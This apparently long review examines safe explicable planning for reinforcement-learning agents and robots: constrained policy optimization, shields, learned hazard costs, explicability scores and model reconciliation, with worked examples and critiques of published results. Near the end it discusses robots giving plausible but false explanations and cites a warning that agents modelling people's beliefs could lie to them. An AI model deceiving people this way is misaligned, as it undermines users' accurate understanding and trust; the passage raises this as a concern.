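J₁(new policy) ≤ d₁ + √(2κ) γε / (1 − γ)²

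Here ε is the most that the expected cost from any state could change if the agent followed the new policy instead of the old one for one step. With κ and ε both at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the bound allows an overshoot of 14 falls. A fall at the cliff ends the run, so a run can have at most one, and the bound is no help. In practice CPO did much better, keeping the safety cost almost exactly at the limit in the simpler simulations.

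### Recovering from a violation

Estimates are never perfect, so an update can leave the agent with a policy that breaks a limit. SEPS then ignores the surrogate reward for a while and takes the step that reduces the violation fastest:

x = −√(2κ / b₁ᵀH⁻¹b₁) H⁻¹b₁

In the two-weight example, the agent lowers the second weight by 1, which cuts the expected number of falls by 0.1.

When the return is below its floor, the agent has to move in the direction that raises it. Hanni and colleagues print one formula with a leading minus sign for both limits. With their definition of b₀, this formula would lower the return further, so the floor needs a plus sign instead. If the agent breaks both limits, it combines the two recovery steps. This works if the steps are compatible, but if the agent can only raise the return by accepting more falls, the steps may largely cancel out.

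*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows with a small example that recovery steps can also trap the agent in a safe but useless policy. The agent first decides whether to enter a second state, where one action earns a reward and the other risks a safety cost. The best policy always enters and takes the rewarding action, which is perfectly safe.

Suppose the agent starts by choosing at random and the cost limit is zero. Each recovery step makes the risky action less likely but never makes entering more likely, because entering still carries some risk. An agent that enters half the time at first can therefore never earn more than half of the best possible reward.

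Wagner and colleagues also compared methods on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with the cost limit at zero. In a task where a robot had to reach a goal among many hazards, CPO completed 86% of runs without a violation but averaged a reward of −1.5. Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction. It averaged a reward of 2.4, but only 68% of its runs were free of violations. In another task, where a hopping robot had to obey a speed limit, both methods kept to the limit in essentially every run and earned similar rewards, so the trap doesn't affect every task.

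The return floor in SEPS might help here, because if an agent stays safe by doing nothing, its return would fall below the floor and the next recovery step would push it back towards its task. Hanni and colleagues add that SEPS could use successors to CPO. One of these, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), uses projections to keep the problem at each update solvable. Another, C-TRPO, builds the safety limit into the trust region, but it still switches to a recovery step when the policy is unsafe, as *CSPO* (2026) explains.

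### What SEPS leaves out

SEPS drops the entropy terms of the KL score because keeping them would mean choosing another weight. The agent therefore stays with a narrow set of the most expected behaviours within the limits.

Hanni and colleagues also assume that the agent already has the surrogate reward, so someone has to collect people's comparisons and fit u to them before the search begins. The scale of u no longer matters, because the agent never adds u to its return.

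The level of u still matters when runs differ in length. Suppose that in case B the observer gives the edge a probability of 0.7, the middle route 0.2 and the far route 0.1. Ignoring falls, the correct surrogate totals are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. If the learned u is too high by 1 at every step, the totals become 5.64, 6.39 and 7.70. The agent then rates the far route as the most expected because it has the most steps. This error happens to favour safety at the cliff, but elsewhere it would reward an agent for taking extra steps until it reached its return floor.

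### Safety on average and safety in every run

A limit of 0.05 expected falls allows one run in 20 to end in a fall. If a hazard can occur more than once in a run, the average is even less informative. In one simulation, Hanni and colleagues set the limit on the cost of collisions at 2.5. If each collision adds 1 to the cost and we ignore discounting, an agent could meet this limit with two or three collisions in every run, or with 25 collisions in one run out of ten and none in the rest.

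Discounting loosens the limit further, because later harm counts for less. With γ at 0.99, a fall at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the total cost, so a limit of 0.01 would allow about a 7.5% chance of a fall at that step.

Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit suits gradual costs, such as wear or battery use, but not events that should never happen, such as a robot hitting someone. If costs can't be negative, an expected cost of zero means that the chance of any violation is also zero, so an agent that meets a limit of zero is safe in every run. In their tests, however, CPO broke a limit of zero in 14% of runs on the goal task. They say this kind of failure happens partly because violations are too rare for the agent to learn much from them.

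Rare events are also hard to measure. An agent with a 3% chance of falling in each run has nearly a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without a fall, so that result isn't good evidence that an agent meets a limit of 0.01.

One remedy is to leave a safety margin. Achiam and colleagues added the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the hazard measure, which otherwise counts only being in one. The measure then rises as the agent approaches danger, which gives the agent more to learn from. In their tests, this made up for nearly all of the method's approximation errors. The estimate comes from a learned model, so it can still be wrong in places the agent has rarely visited.

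The guarantees during training also assume that the first policy meets the limits. An untrained network may violate them, so a designer would be wise to start in a simulator or with a cautious policy.

### Conflicting limits and extra hazards

Sometimes no policy can meet both a return floor and a hazard limit. Suppose a rockfall in case B lengthens the far route to 30 steps, which lowers its return to 70. With a return floor of 80 and a limit of 0.01 falls, the far route's return is too low and the middle route causes too many falls. Mixing the routes doesn't help, because the fall limit lets the agent take the middle route on only a fifth of its runs, and the average return is then about 72.5, still below the floor.

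Hanni and colleagues suggest relaxing the return floor in such cases, which makes sense because the floor protects efficiency rather than safety. They don't say how far to relax it. One option would be to train the agent on the task reward alone, under the same hazard limits, and set the floor no higher than the return it achieves. This would take an extra round of training, and the agent might not find the best return.

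The formulas cover only two constraints, which in SEPS are the return floor and one hazard. Each extra constraint doubles the number of combinations that can be active, so a floor with four hazards would have 32 cases instead of four. Achiam and colleagues describe CPO for any number of constraints, although Hanni and colleagues present the limit as a gap in CPO that they have partly filled. Achiam and colleagues solve the one-constraint case with a formula and propose a numerical search for the rest. With a floor and four hazards, the search would have only six unknowns, however large the network. The CPO experiments used one constraint, so they didn't test how well the search works.

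Speed may be the bigger obstacle. When Hanni and colleagues replaced their formulas with a general-purpose solver, it did not produce solutions in a reasonable time.

### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

For stricter safety, Hanni and colleagues suggest shielding. A shield is a separate program that checks the agent's options at each step and blocks those that are too risky. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability that the agent will violate a safety rule within a set number of steps, even if it behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the safest one.

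In one test world, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and on each move it has a 5% chance of sliding in the wrong direction. With the threshold at 7.5%, the shield blocks a move north from one square because the risk of ending up in a hole is about 8%.

If the agent at the cliff has to commit to a route at the start, a shield with a threshold of 1% blocks both the edge and the middle route on every run. A CMDP limit of 0.01 would let the agent take the middle route occasionally, because that limit applies to the average risk across runs. Even with a shield, small risks can still add up over a run. If the agent can leave the edge after any step and the threshold is 6%, the shield allows all five exposed steps because each has a 5% risk, although together they carry a 22.6% chance of a fall. A threshold of zero prevents this, and Rieder and colleagues use one in a motorway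 test where the car has to keep a safe distance.

A shield needs a model of the parts of the world that matter for safety, with a finite number of states and known probabilities. It also needs a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps". SEPS needs only a cost signal when something hazardous happens, and it can learn in continuous worlds whose dynamics nobody has written down.

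The model can become large. For a three-lane motorway on which the car can change speed, the shield's lookup table has 232,216 entries. The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the model leaves out the slips in case B, the shield will let the agent walk along the edge.

SEPS could choose the most expected behaviour while a shield blocks the worst actions. However, blocking an action might surprise an observer who doesn't know about the hazard. To address this, Rieder and colleagues generate small decision trees that show which conditions make an action unsafe, but they haven't yet tested these on users.

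### Where hazard costs come from

SEPS assumes someone has already written a cost function for each hazard. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) learn about hazards from people instead. They build a simulator from recordings of past behaviour, and a person drives a car in it for a few minutes, sometimes unsafely on purpose. The person then compares pairs of short clips, saying whether each one is safe and, if both are, which is better. Training gives more weight to choices based on safety.

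In a racing game, a driver trained on about an hour of answers spent significantly less time on the grass than drivers trained on plain preferences. It also earned a significantly lower return than the best of them because it slowed down for corners.

The quality of the safety answers mattered most. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, performance fell only slightly, but the method broke down once 15% of the safety-critical answers were wrong. A second person answered the same questions and, excluding those either person skipped, disagreed with the first on about 2% of the safety-critical ones and 23% of the others. Two people are too few for firm conclusions, but it would be encouraging for SEPS if people agreed more about what is unsafe than about what is good driving.

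Kazantzidis and colleagues combine everything into one learned reward, so there are no separate limits and the designer still has to choose weights. In a version with potholes and other cars, they slightly lowered the weight on collisions to keep the car off the grass. The car then also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them. People name the hazard when they reject a clip, so their answers could instead train a separate cost function for each hazard, which SEPS could then limit directly.

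The person who labels the hazards would have to know about them, though. In case B, the observer believes the edge is safe and would mark a clip of the agent walking along it as safe. A cost function trained on such answers would leave out the risk that the limit is meant to control. So the hazard costs have to come from someone who knows that the path is slippery, even though the surrogate reward should come from the people whose expectations the agent tries to meet.

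## What the paths look like near hazards

Most published tests of explicable behaviour near hazards use small maps and compare three paths on each: the best path in the agent's model, the path the observer expects, and the explicable path the method produces. How these paths differ depends mainly on which model is wrong and what it is wrong about.

### When the observer fears too much

The small cliff world in Safe Explicable Planning is a grid of four rows and five columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and the goal is in the bottom right, with three cliff squares between them. The agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for a fall, and in its own model loses 1 for every other square. The optimal path goes up one square, along the cliff edge and down to the goal, which takes six moves. The expected path goes up to the top row before crossing, which takes ten.

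Hanni and colleagues gave the observer two false beliefs. In reality, 90% of the agent's moves succeed and the rest leave it where it is, so it can't slip to the side. The observer thinks that only 70% succeed, 20% veer to one side, and 10% fail. The observer also thinks the ground is rougher near the cliff, with a penalty of 10 points for a square beside the cliff and 5 for a square in the next row.

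Hanni and colleagues' estimate of 0.957 for δ left out failed moves. If one move in ten fails, the six-move path takes 6.7 tries on average and the ten-move detour takes 11.1. Without discounting, their returns are 93.3 and 88.9. The detour then keeps only 95.2% of the optimal return, so a δ of 0.957 would narrowly rule out this path, which it was meant to allow.

With δ at 0.90, the exact search found three policies that no other safe policy dominates. From the starting corner, their returns in the observer's model are 37.1, 28.8 and 13.6. Hanni and colleagues preferred the policy that scores 37.1 because its path is simpler, while their greedy search found the one that scores 28.8. The policy that scores 13.6 is in the set only because it does better from some other squares. All three returns are low partly because the cliff begins right beside the starting corner, so in the observer's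 model the agent has a 10% chance of going over it on the first move.

The large cliff world has the same four rows but 100 columns, with 98 cliff squares. The agent gains 1,000 points for reaching the goal and loses 1,000 for falling. In the observer's model, an agent that walks along the whole edge has at most a 0.9⁹⁸ chance of reaching the goal, or about 3 in 100,000. With δ at 0.95, the explicable paths move away from the edge, but not as far as the expected path does.

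The floor alone doesn't explain why they stop short, because the expected path takes only four more moves than the optimal one, which reduces a return of about 900 only slightly. Discounting increases this loss because the extra moves delay the large reward at the end. The table ignores failed moves and uses an illustrative discount factor of 0.99.

| Route | Moves | Return without discounting | Share of optimum | Return with discounting | Share of optimum |
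|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge row | 101 | 899 | 100% | 299 | 100% |
| Middle row | 103 | 897 | 99.8% | 291 | 97.3% |
| Top row | 105 | 895 | 99.6% | 283 | 94.7% |

With this discount, a floor of 0.95 rules out the top row and allows the middle one. So the distance the agent keeps from the cliff can depend on the discount factor as much as on δ. Hanni and colleagues also grouped similar squares, which may have shaped the paths too.

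The wumpus chases the agent through a cave laid out as a five-by-five grid. The agent gains 30 points for each of the two gold coins and 100 for reaching the exit. It loses 100 points if it meets the wumpus and 0.1 for each step. The agent always moves where it intends to, but the observer thinks it may veer or stall, as in the cliff world. On the optimal path, the agent picks up both coins with the wumpus close behind. On the expected path, it keeps clear of the wumpus, picks up one coin and leaves.

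With δ at 0.90, the explicable path picks up both coins but takes a longer route to stay clear of the wumpus. The rewards make this predictable. If we ignore discounting, the steps and the risk of being caught, two coins and the exit are worth 160, so the floor is 144. One coin and the exit are worth only 130, so the agent has to fetch both. A 50-step detour loses only 5 points, so the agent can go well out of its way to avoid the wumpus and still stay above the floor.

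The exact search returned 197 policies, and Hanni and colleagues drew the one that kept the greatest average distance from the wumpus, so the published picture of this path is flattering. The greedy search's path is a fairer example because nobody picked it for its caution, and it also kept away from the wumpus for most of the way.

Explicable Policy Search, which uses a weighted sum instead of a floor, produces a similar detour. Gong and Zhang tested it on four maps, D1 to D4, each seven units square, where the agent can move in any direction. In D1 and D2 the agent starts at the top left and the goal is at the top right, with a pit in the way. The agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for entering the pit and loses 1 for each step. It also gains points for getting closer to the goal. In D2 the pit is one block lower than in D1, which gives the agent a second way past it.

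Random noise shifts each of the agent's moves slightly. The noise is the same everywhere, but the observer thinks the agent is less steady near the pit. An agent trained only on its own return takes the shortest path, while the explicable agent takes a wider path around the pit. The detour lowers its average return by 1.9 points in D1 and 1.6 in D2.

Gong and Zhang also raised the reconciliation factor λ from 0 to 3, which gradually moved the path from the optimal one towards the expected one. When they gave the simulated observer correct beliefs, the explicable agent went back to the optimal path. This suggests that the detour came from the observer's fear of the pit rather than a side effect of the method.

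### When the observer misses a danger

In D3 and D4, the agent starts at the top left and the goal is at the bottom right, with an impassable block in the middle. One route runs along the top over ice, with a pit at its right end. The other runs down the left side over sand. The observer thinks the agent will slip on the ice and cross the sand easily, so they expect it to take the sand route.

The agent handles ice well in both maps, which differ only in how the sand affects it. It easily gets stuck in the sand in D3, but the sand in D4 only slows it down. The explicable agent took the icy route in D3, against the observer's expectation, and the sandy route in D4. It therefore did what the observer expected when this only slowed it down, but not when it would have ruined the task.

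That behaviour is desirable, but it depends on the weight λ. If λ were high enough, the agent in D3 would drive into the sand.

Hanni and colleagues gave a similar problem to a real robot, a wheeled MOVO with arms. It had to fetch a napkin from a side table for a person sitting at a dining table. The person expected it to put the napkin beside their plate, but a vase of water stood in the way. In the robot's model, reaching straight past the vase was certain to knock it over. The optimal plan took two steps, picking up the napkin and putting it down next to the vase, away from the person.

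With δ at 0.85, the robot picked up the napkin, drove round to the person's side and put the napkin by the plate. With δ at 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first, then picked up the napkin and put it by the plate.

The lower floor produced a riskier plan. In the robot's model, each attempt to move the vase succeeds 90% of the time, tips it over 5% of the time and leaves it in place 5% of the time. If the robot keeps trying until the vase moves or tips over, the chance of a spill is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. A spill loses 10 points and placing the napkin gains 10, so the plan's expected score is about 8.9 out of 10 before discounting. A floor of 0.80 therefore allows a plan that causes a spill about once in 19 runs.

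The observer may not find this plan any more natural. In the observer's model the vase isn't an obstacle, so moving it and driving round it are equally unnecessary. Both plans take three steps and end with the napkin by the plate, so they should have the same explicability score under the published rewards and probabilities. The greedy search accepts changes that leave the score the same, so the robot may have moved the vase only because of the order in which the search tried the actions.

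The experiment also mixes what people expect with what they want. The observer's model gives 10 points for a napkin by the plate and nothing for a napkin elsewhere, while the robot's model gives 10 points for either. The person wants the napkin within reach, but the designers' reward doesn't account for this, so part of the benefit of "explicable" behaviour is better service.

In their 2025 paper, Hanni and colleagues tried SEPS on a related problem with a UR5 robot arm and a glass. They also used PointGoal, a simulated task in which a small robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Here the observer misjudges a real danger, and the hazard limit moves the learned path away from the path the observer expects.

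### When only the task is in dispute

PointButton is the other simulated task in the 2025 paper. In the standard version, which *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) describes, the robot has to reach and touch the highlighted button among several on a floor. In the SEPS test, the agent and the observer disagree only about the task. The agent can therefore follow the expected path, which need not be dangerous but serves a different purpose from the designer's.

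Removing a part of the method changes the path in a predictable way, which shows what that part does. If the agent maximises its own return instead of the surrogate reward, it ignores what the observer expects. Without the return floor, the problem no longer includes the designer's task, so the agent does whatever the observer expects within the hazard limits. Without the hazard limits, the agent may run into obstacles whenever that makes its behaviour more expected or keeps its return above the floor.

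A policy may balance the designer's aims and the observer's expectations across many runs without combining them in any single run. Suppose the agent can press one button per run. The button the designer wants pressed is worth 10 points, the one the observer expects is worth nothing, and the floor is an average of 6 points. The most explicable policy that meets the floor presses the designer's button on 60% of runs and the observer's on the other 40%. An observer who watches several runs will see the agent switch buttons for no visible reason, which is another drawback of floors that apply only on average.

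### Scores near 95 on a scale that stops at zero

Gong and Zhang compared their agent with three others on D1 to D4. The return-only agent uses soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. The expectation-only agent learns from the observer's comparisons and ignores the designer's reward. The third agent uses policy shaping, which multiplies the action probabilities of two policies, one trained on the designer's reward and the other on the observer's comparisons. Each table cell gives the average return followed by the average explicability score over 100 runs.

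| Map | Explicable Policy Search | Return only | Expectation only | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 95.53 / 94.87 | 97.46 / 92.57 | 74.51 / 73.01 | 93.91 / 89.17 |
| D2 | 94.07 / 92.10 | 95.65 / 91.00 | 23.28 / 20.94 | 95.55 / 90.66 |
| D3 | 96.80 / 94.72 | 94.47 / 91.88 | −50.76 / −50.79 | −178.76 / −181.46 |
| D4 | 92.37 / 92.17 | 93.27 / 90.77 | 26.52 / 26.49 | 90.11 / 90.11 |

In D3, the explicable agent got a higher return than the agent trained only to maximise return, so the return-only path can't be optimal. The "optimal" path in such a drawing is the best one that a learning program found.

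The explicability scores are harder to interpret. Gong and Zhang's score is a negative KL divergence, which can't exceed zero, so a score of 94.87 is impossible. The published formula also contains a constant, but that would raise all four agents' scores on a map by the same amount, so it wouldn't explain why the scores follow the returns so closely.

The likeliest explanation is that the published score already includes the return. Subtracting the return from each score leaves these numbers:

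| Map | Explicable Policy Search | Return only | Expectation only | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | −0.66 | −4.89 | −1.50 | −4.74 |
| D2 | −1.97 | −4.65 | −2.34 | −4.89 |
| D3 | −2.08 | −2.59 | −0.03 | −2.70 |
| D4 | −0.20 | −2.50 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

All 16 numbers are zero or negative, as we would expect of a negative KL divergence, perhaps multiplied by a weight. They also fit the paths. The explicable agent loses 2.08 in D3, where it goes against the observer's expectations, and only 0.20 in D4, where it takes the route they expect. The expectation-only agent loses almost nothing on either map.

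Gong and Zhang don't say that they calculated the score this way, so this is an inference. If it is right, it changes their conclusion that their agent had the highest explicability score on every map. On the corrected numbers, their agent still scores higher than the return-only agent on every map, and it has the highest score in D1 and D2. But the expectation-only agent scores highest in D3, and two other agents score slightly higher than theirs in D4. This wouldn't mean their agent failed, because an agent that ignores its own task should find it easier to meet expectations. The expectation-only agent did so in D3, but it got stuck as a result.

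### What a single line leaves out

Hanni and colleagues mostly draw each policy as a single line showing its most likely trajectory. This does little harm in the cliff worlds, because the real agent never slips. Where real slips are possible, such a drawing can badly mislead. In case B of the earlier cliff example, the most likely trajectory reaches the goal on both the middle route and the edge, so the two routes look equally safe in the drawings, although the agent falls far more often on the edge.

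The problem gets worse as the path gets longer. On a cliff of 98 squares with a 5% chance of slipping at each one, a drawing that follows the most probable result of each move would still end at the goal, but the agent would get there on fewer than one run in 100. A picture of the MOVO robot setting the vase down safely likewise leaves out the 5.3% chance of a spill.

The spread of the results sometimes hints at behaviour that a drawing of a path leaves out. Policy shaping looked successful in D4, with an average return of 90.11, but its standard deviation was 14.79, compared with 1.80 for the explicable agent. A single run that ended about 150 points below the others would be enough to cause this. In D1, the expectation-only agent's standard deviation of 29.92 also suggests that some of its runs differed greatly from others.

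A better picture would draw many runs from the same starting point as thin lines and mark wherever the agent touches a hazard. In 100 runs of the middle route in case B, about five lines would end at the cliff. With only 20 runs, there is a 36% chance that none ends in a fall, but with 60 the chance is below 5%. *ROSARL* (2023) does something similar for a hard version of PointGoal. It shows sampled runs in two groups, successes and failures, and a run fails if it hits a hazard or takes more than 1,000 steps to reach the goal. Readers also need to know what share of all the runs each group represents, because panels of equal size can make failures look more or less common than they are.

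The same picture should show the expected path as a dashed line, or as a shaded band if the observer is unsure. Without it, a reader can see that the agent took a detour but not whether the detour brought it closer to what the observer expected. Gong and Zhang put the expected path in a separate panel beside the others. They also map the learned surrogate reward, using brighter areas to show where the observer should find the agent's behaviour more expected. They describe this map as too uncertain to guide the agent by itself, although it works well when added to the agent's own reward.

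A drawing of the route can't show how often or how badly the agent breaks a limit, so it needs a second plot showing the safety cost of each run. A histogram would distinguish frequent small collisions from rare severe ones, a difference that an average can hide.

Averages are still useful for comparing methods if reward and cost are reported together, as they are in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). In one of its tasks, a four-legged robot has to press buttons while keeping its average cost to 25 or less. A standard method with no safety limit earned a reward of 38.70 at a cost of 110.60. A version of that method that takes the limit into account earned only 3.63, but at a cost of 21.60. Constrained Policy Optimization, the method on which SEPS builds, earned 4.50 at a cost of 100.30, about four times the limit. Someone who saw only the rewards would pick the agent with no limit and would not know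 that Constrained Policy Optimization had exceeded its own.

These plots all show policies after training, and training again could produce a different policy. The return and cost curves for SEPS average only three training runs. If one training run in five produced an unsafe policy, a set of three runs would include no unsafe policies about half the time, and a set of ten about 11% of the time. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* averages its results over ten training runs. Testing one trained policy 100 times doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only how that policy behaves.

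### A map of the policy with its risks

Another approach draws the policy as a graph instead of a path. An earlier method, CAPS, groups similar states into nodes, describes each node in English, and joins the nodes with arrows for the agent's actions and their probabilities. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) adds estimates to each node of the task reward the agent can still expect and its risk of future safety violations. If the agent has separate policies for its task and for safety, each arrow also shows which policy chose the action.

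In case B at the cliff, a graph like this could show a risk of 0.049 on the middle route, while a drawing of the most likely trajectory would show nothing wrong. A designer could also see whether the agent turned away from the edge for the sake of its task or for safety. But the graph doesn't include what the observer expects. To use it for explicable behaviour, a designer would have to add the observer's expected action at each node, and perhaps their estimate of the risk. It would then be easy to see where the agent and the observer disagree, and where those disagreements are dangerous.

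Grouping the states also hides differences in risk, because each node shows an average. If nine states in a group carry no risk and the tenth has a 50% chance of a fall, the node shows 5%. Risk can change sharply in one step near a hazard, so the groups there need to be small.

Shefin and colleagues tested how well the graphs matched the behaviour of five agents in a simulated navigation task. The graphs predicted 63.4% of an ordinary agent's actions, but only 32% to 34% for the three agents with safety training. The normalised error in the risk estimates ranged from 33.2% to 62.8%. The paper's introduction gives the error as less than 33.5%, but this was true for only one of the five agents. The graphs are therefore better for finding places to investigate than for measuring risk exactly.

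These graphs can still help developers find weak points. Shefin and colleagues identified the high-risk nodes in an agent's graph and forced the agent to take bad actions there. At an attack rate of 50%, this reduced its safety by about 72%. They then added a shield, which handed control to a separate safety policy whenever the estimated risk passed a threshold, and redrew the graph to see what had changed.

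The researchers also asked 270 people to predict and explain the agents' behaviour. Some saw only the two estimates for individual states, some saw a plain CAPS graph, and some saw the graph plus the estimates. For agents under attack with no protection, people answered 60.37% of the questions correctly with either kind of graph and 48.14% with the estimates alone. For protected agents, the averages were 77.4% with the graph plus estimates, 73.7% with the plain graph and 68.88% with the estimates alone.

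The size of the full version's advantage over the plain graph is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. The breakdown by agent gives the plain graph 80%, 40.2% and 73.3%, which average 64.5%, not the published 73.7%. The full version therefore led by either about 4 points or about 13.

When participants judged which of two agents was safer, the extra information made no clear difference. On average, 84% chose correctly with the plain graph and 81% with the full version, compared with 70% with the estimates alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from seeing the whole policy at once.

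Because large policies need a shorter summary, Rieder and colleagues plan to focus their explanations of shields on the states a trained agent visits most often. This would make the explanations easier to read, but near a hazard the rare states are often the important ones. If the agent reaches the cliff edge in one run in 20, a summary of its usual behaviour could leave it out.

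## When to act as expected and when to explain

The agents in these tests never explain themselves. An agent that can communicate has another option, which is to take its own best path and tell the observer the reason. The case for conforming to expectations instead rests on three premises:

- Surprising people has a cost.
- The agent can estimate what people expect.
- Conforming costs less than surprising people, and less than explaining.

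### What a surprise costs

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 326 people to bet on whether a robot arm would put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before and after watching a video, each person staked $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. Together, these gave a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

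The average score fell by 3.40 when the robot fumbled the bottle and by 2.46 when it froze. It fell by only 0.67 when the robot smoothly binned a stapler instead, and it rose by 0.19 when the robot binned a reusable flask, which 42% of viewers took for a success. After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, the evidence that the type of failure matters was just short of their threshold. They found no evidence that a failure did any harm when the robot went on to succeed in the same video.

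People therefore seem to mind signs of incompetence more than departures from the plan. An agent that smoothly takes an odd route to its goal may still seem almost as reliable. But bets on an agent's success don't measure alarm, mental effort or the urge to press the stop button, and the videos showed nothing dangerous.

Irregularity itself seems to make people think less of an agent. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed on purpose in three of them. Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the robot repeated one kind of failure than when it failed in three different ways. An agent that always departs from expectations in the same way might likewise become easier to accept.

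### Estimating expectations, and the price of meeting them

An agent can estimate what people expect fairly well when it knows which facts they lack, for example when it knows that a rescue commander is using an old map. This is harder in a home. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that the robot knows the user's mental model, because the user would have to describe all of it.

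A rougher estimate of what people expect may be enough for deciding when to explain. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) give the robot a list of the actions people expect to follow each action. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains the action and then adds it to the list. A mistake in the list leads to an unnecessary explanation or a missing one. Mistakes do more harm when an agent changes its behaviour to match what people expect. If the observer in case A at the cliff already knows that the agent can't slip, taking the far route loses 4 points and still surprises them.

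The agent also loses points every time it conforms, while a person may need to hear a fact only once. Suppose that explaining that the ground is firm in case A would lose the agent 10 points. Conforming loses less than that over the first two crossings, but by the third it has lost 12 points. In case B, where the slips are real, walking along the edge lowers the expected return by about 40 points each time, so a warning that loses fewer points than that would be worth giving even for a single crossing.

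### Confirming a false belief

Conforming can also strengthen the false belief that made it necessary. Suppose the observer in case A is 70% sure that the edge is slippery and assumes that the agent knows whether it is. They expect the agent to take the far route rather than the edge with probability 0.9 if the edge is slippery and 0.1 if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, one detour raises their belief that the edge is slippery to 95%, and a second raises it to over 99%. One safe walk along the edge would have lowered it to 17%.

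Most of that drop comes from the agent's choice of route rather than its safe arrival. An observer who thinks the agent knows no more than they do lowers their belief only to 64% after seeing a safe walk, and learns nothing from a detour. The objection is therefore strongest when people treat the agent as an expert. They may then fence off a harmless path or send others the long way round.

The opposite lesson is more dangerous. In case B, if an agent walks along the edge to meet expectations and happens not to fall, the observer has more reason to think the edge is safe and might walk there too. Strict hazard limits reduce this risk by keeping the agent off the edge.

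One reason to act as expected is that explaining is not always possible. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, point out that a robot in a collapsed building or a rover on Mars may have too little bandwidth to explain itself. They add that some beliefs are better changed gradually. After a software update, a robot could reveal a few new manoeuvres at a time and otherwise keep to its old behaviour, to avoid alarming the user.

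A poor connection or an emergency justifies acting as people expect for a while, but the robot can explain what it did once the connection improves or the emergency ends. Changing people's beliefs gradually still requires the robot to do something unfamiliar now and then.

### Model reconciliation

In model reconciliation, the agent keeps its plan and changes the observer's model. It tells the observer facts about its own model until the plan looks like the best one available. A set of facts E is enough to explain plan π if

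C(π, M_H + E) = C∗(M_H + E)

Here M_H is the observer's model, and M_H + E is that model after the explanation. C is the cost of the plan in the updated model, and C∗ is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Researchers call the smallest sufficient set a minimally complete explanation. In case A, telling the observer that the agent cannot slip on the edge is enough.

To find such a set, a program searches through models, starting with the observer's and correcting one fact at a time by adding a missing fact or removing a false one. It solves the planning problem again in each corrected model and stops when the agent's plan is optimal in one of them.

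This kind of explanation can only include facts that are true in the agent's model, unlike a story told to reassure the user. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) suggests that, for service robots, a plausible explanation that users will accept may be better than a true one. Such an explanation could leave the user with a new false belief, which is also the problem with conforming. Sreedharan and colleagues warn in their book that an agent able to model people's beliefs can also use them to lie, and they doubt whether we want machines to tell even white lies.

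### How MEGA combines the two

An agent can also conform in part and explain the rest. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, describe a planner that does this, called MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm). Among plans that are optimal in the observer's updated model, it looks for the one that minimises

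|E| + α [C(π, M_A) − C∗(M_A)]

The first term is the number of facts in the explanation. The bracketed term is how much more the plan costs in the agent's model, M_A, than the agent's optimal plan. A higher weight α makes the agent conform less and explain more, while a higher reconciliation factor λ does the opposite.

In one search-and-rescue example, a robot has to photograph a spot in a damaged building, and the commander's map predates the damage. The robot's best route uses a passage that the collapse has opened. To make this route look optimal to the commander, the robot has to report that two stretches are now open and that the stretch the commander expected it to use is blocked. Alternatively, the robot can clear the rubble from another corridor, which takes more effort but only requires it to report the blocked stretch.

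The robot has to explain something, because the route the commander expects no longer exists. Earlier planners that only tried to match expectations couldn't handle this situation. But the shorter explanation leaves the commander unaware of the new passage, which could matter to the next person who enters the building.

The average results from the paper's test maps illustrate the trade-off. The last three columns give the formula's results for these averages, taking 5.5 as the optimal cost.

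| Plan | Facts explained | Plan cost | Total with α = 0.1 | Total with α = 0.3 | Total with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Fully explicable | 0 | 16 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |

The fully explicable plan has the lowest total when α is 0.1, the balanced plan when it is 0.3, and the robot's optimal plan when it is 1. These thresholds are only illustrative because the averages come from different numbers of maps. In these averages, conforming fully nearly triples the plan's cost and saves the robot from explaining two or three facts.

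Chakraborti and colleagues state that setting α to the total number of differences between the models guarantees the robot's optimal plan. This holds if every departure from that plan adds at least one unit of cost. Suppose there are three differences, so α is 3, and a detour adds only 0.1 to the plan's cost but leaves the robot one fewer fact to explain. The detour's total is 2 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.3, which is lower than the total of 3 for following the optimal plan and explaining all three facts.

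Searching through models is slow because each step requires solving a new planning problem. With ten differences between the models, a simplified version of MEGA took between 53 seconds and about 93 minutes on six test problems.

### What people asked about balanced plans

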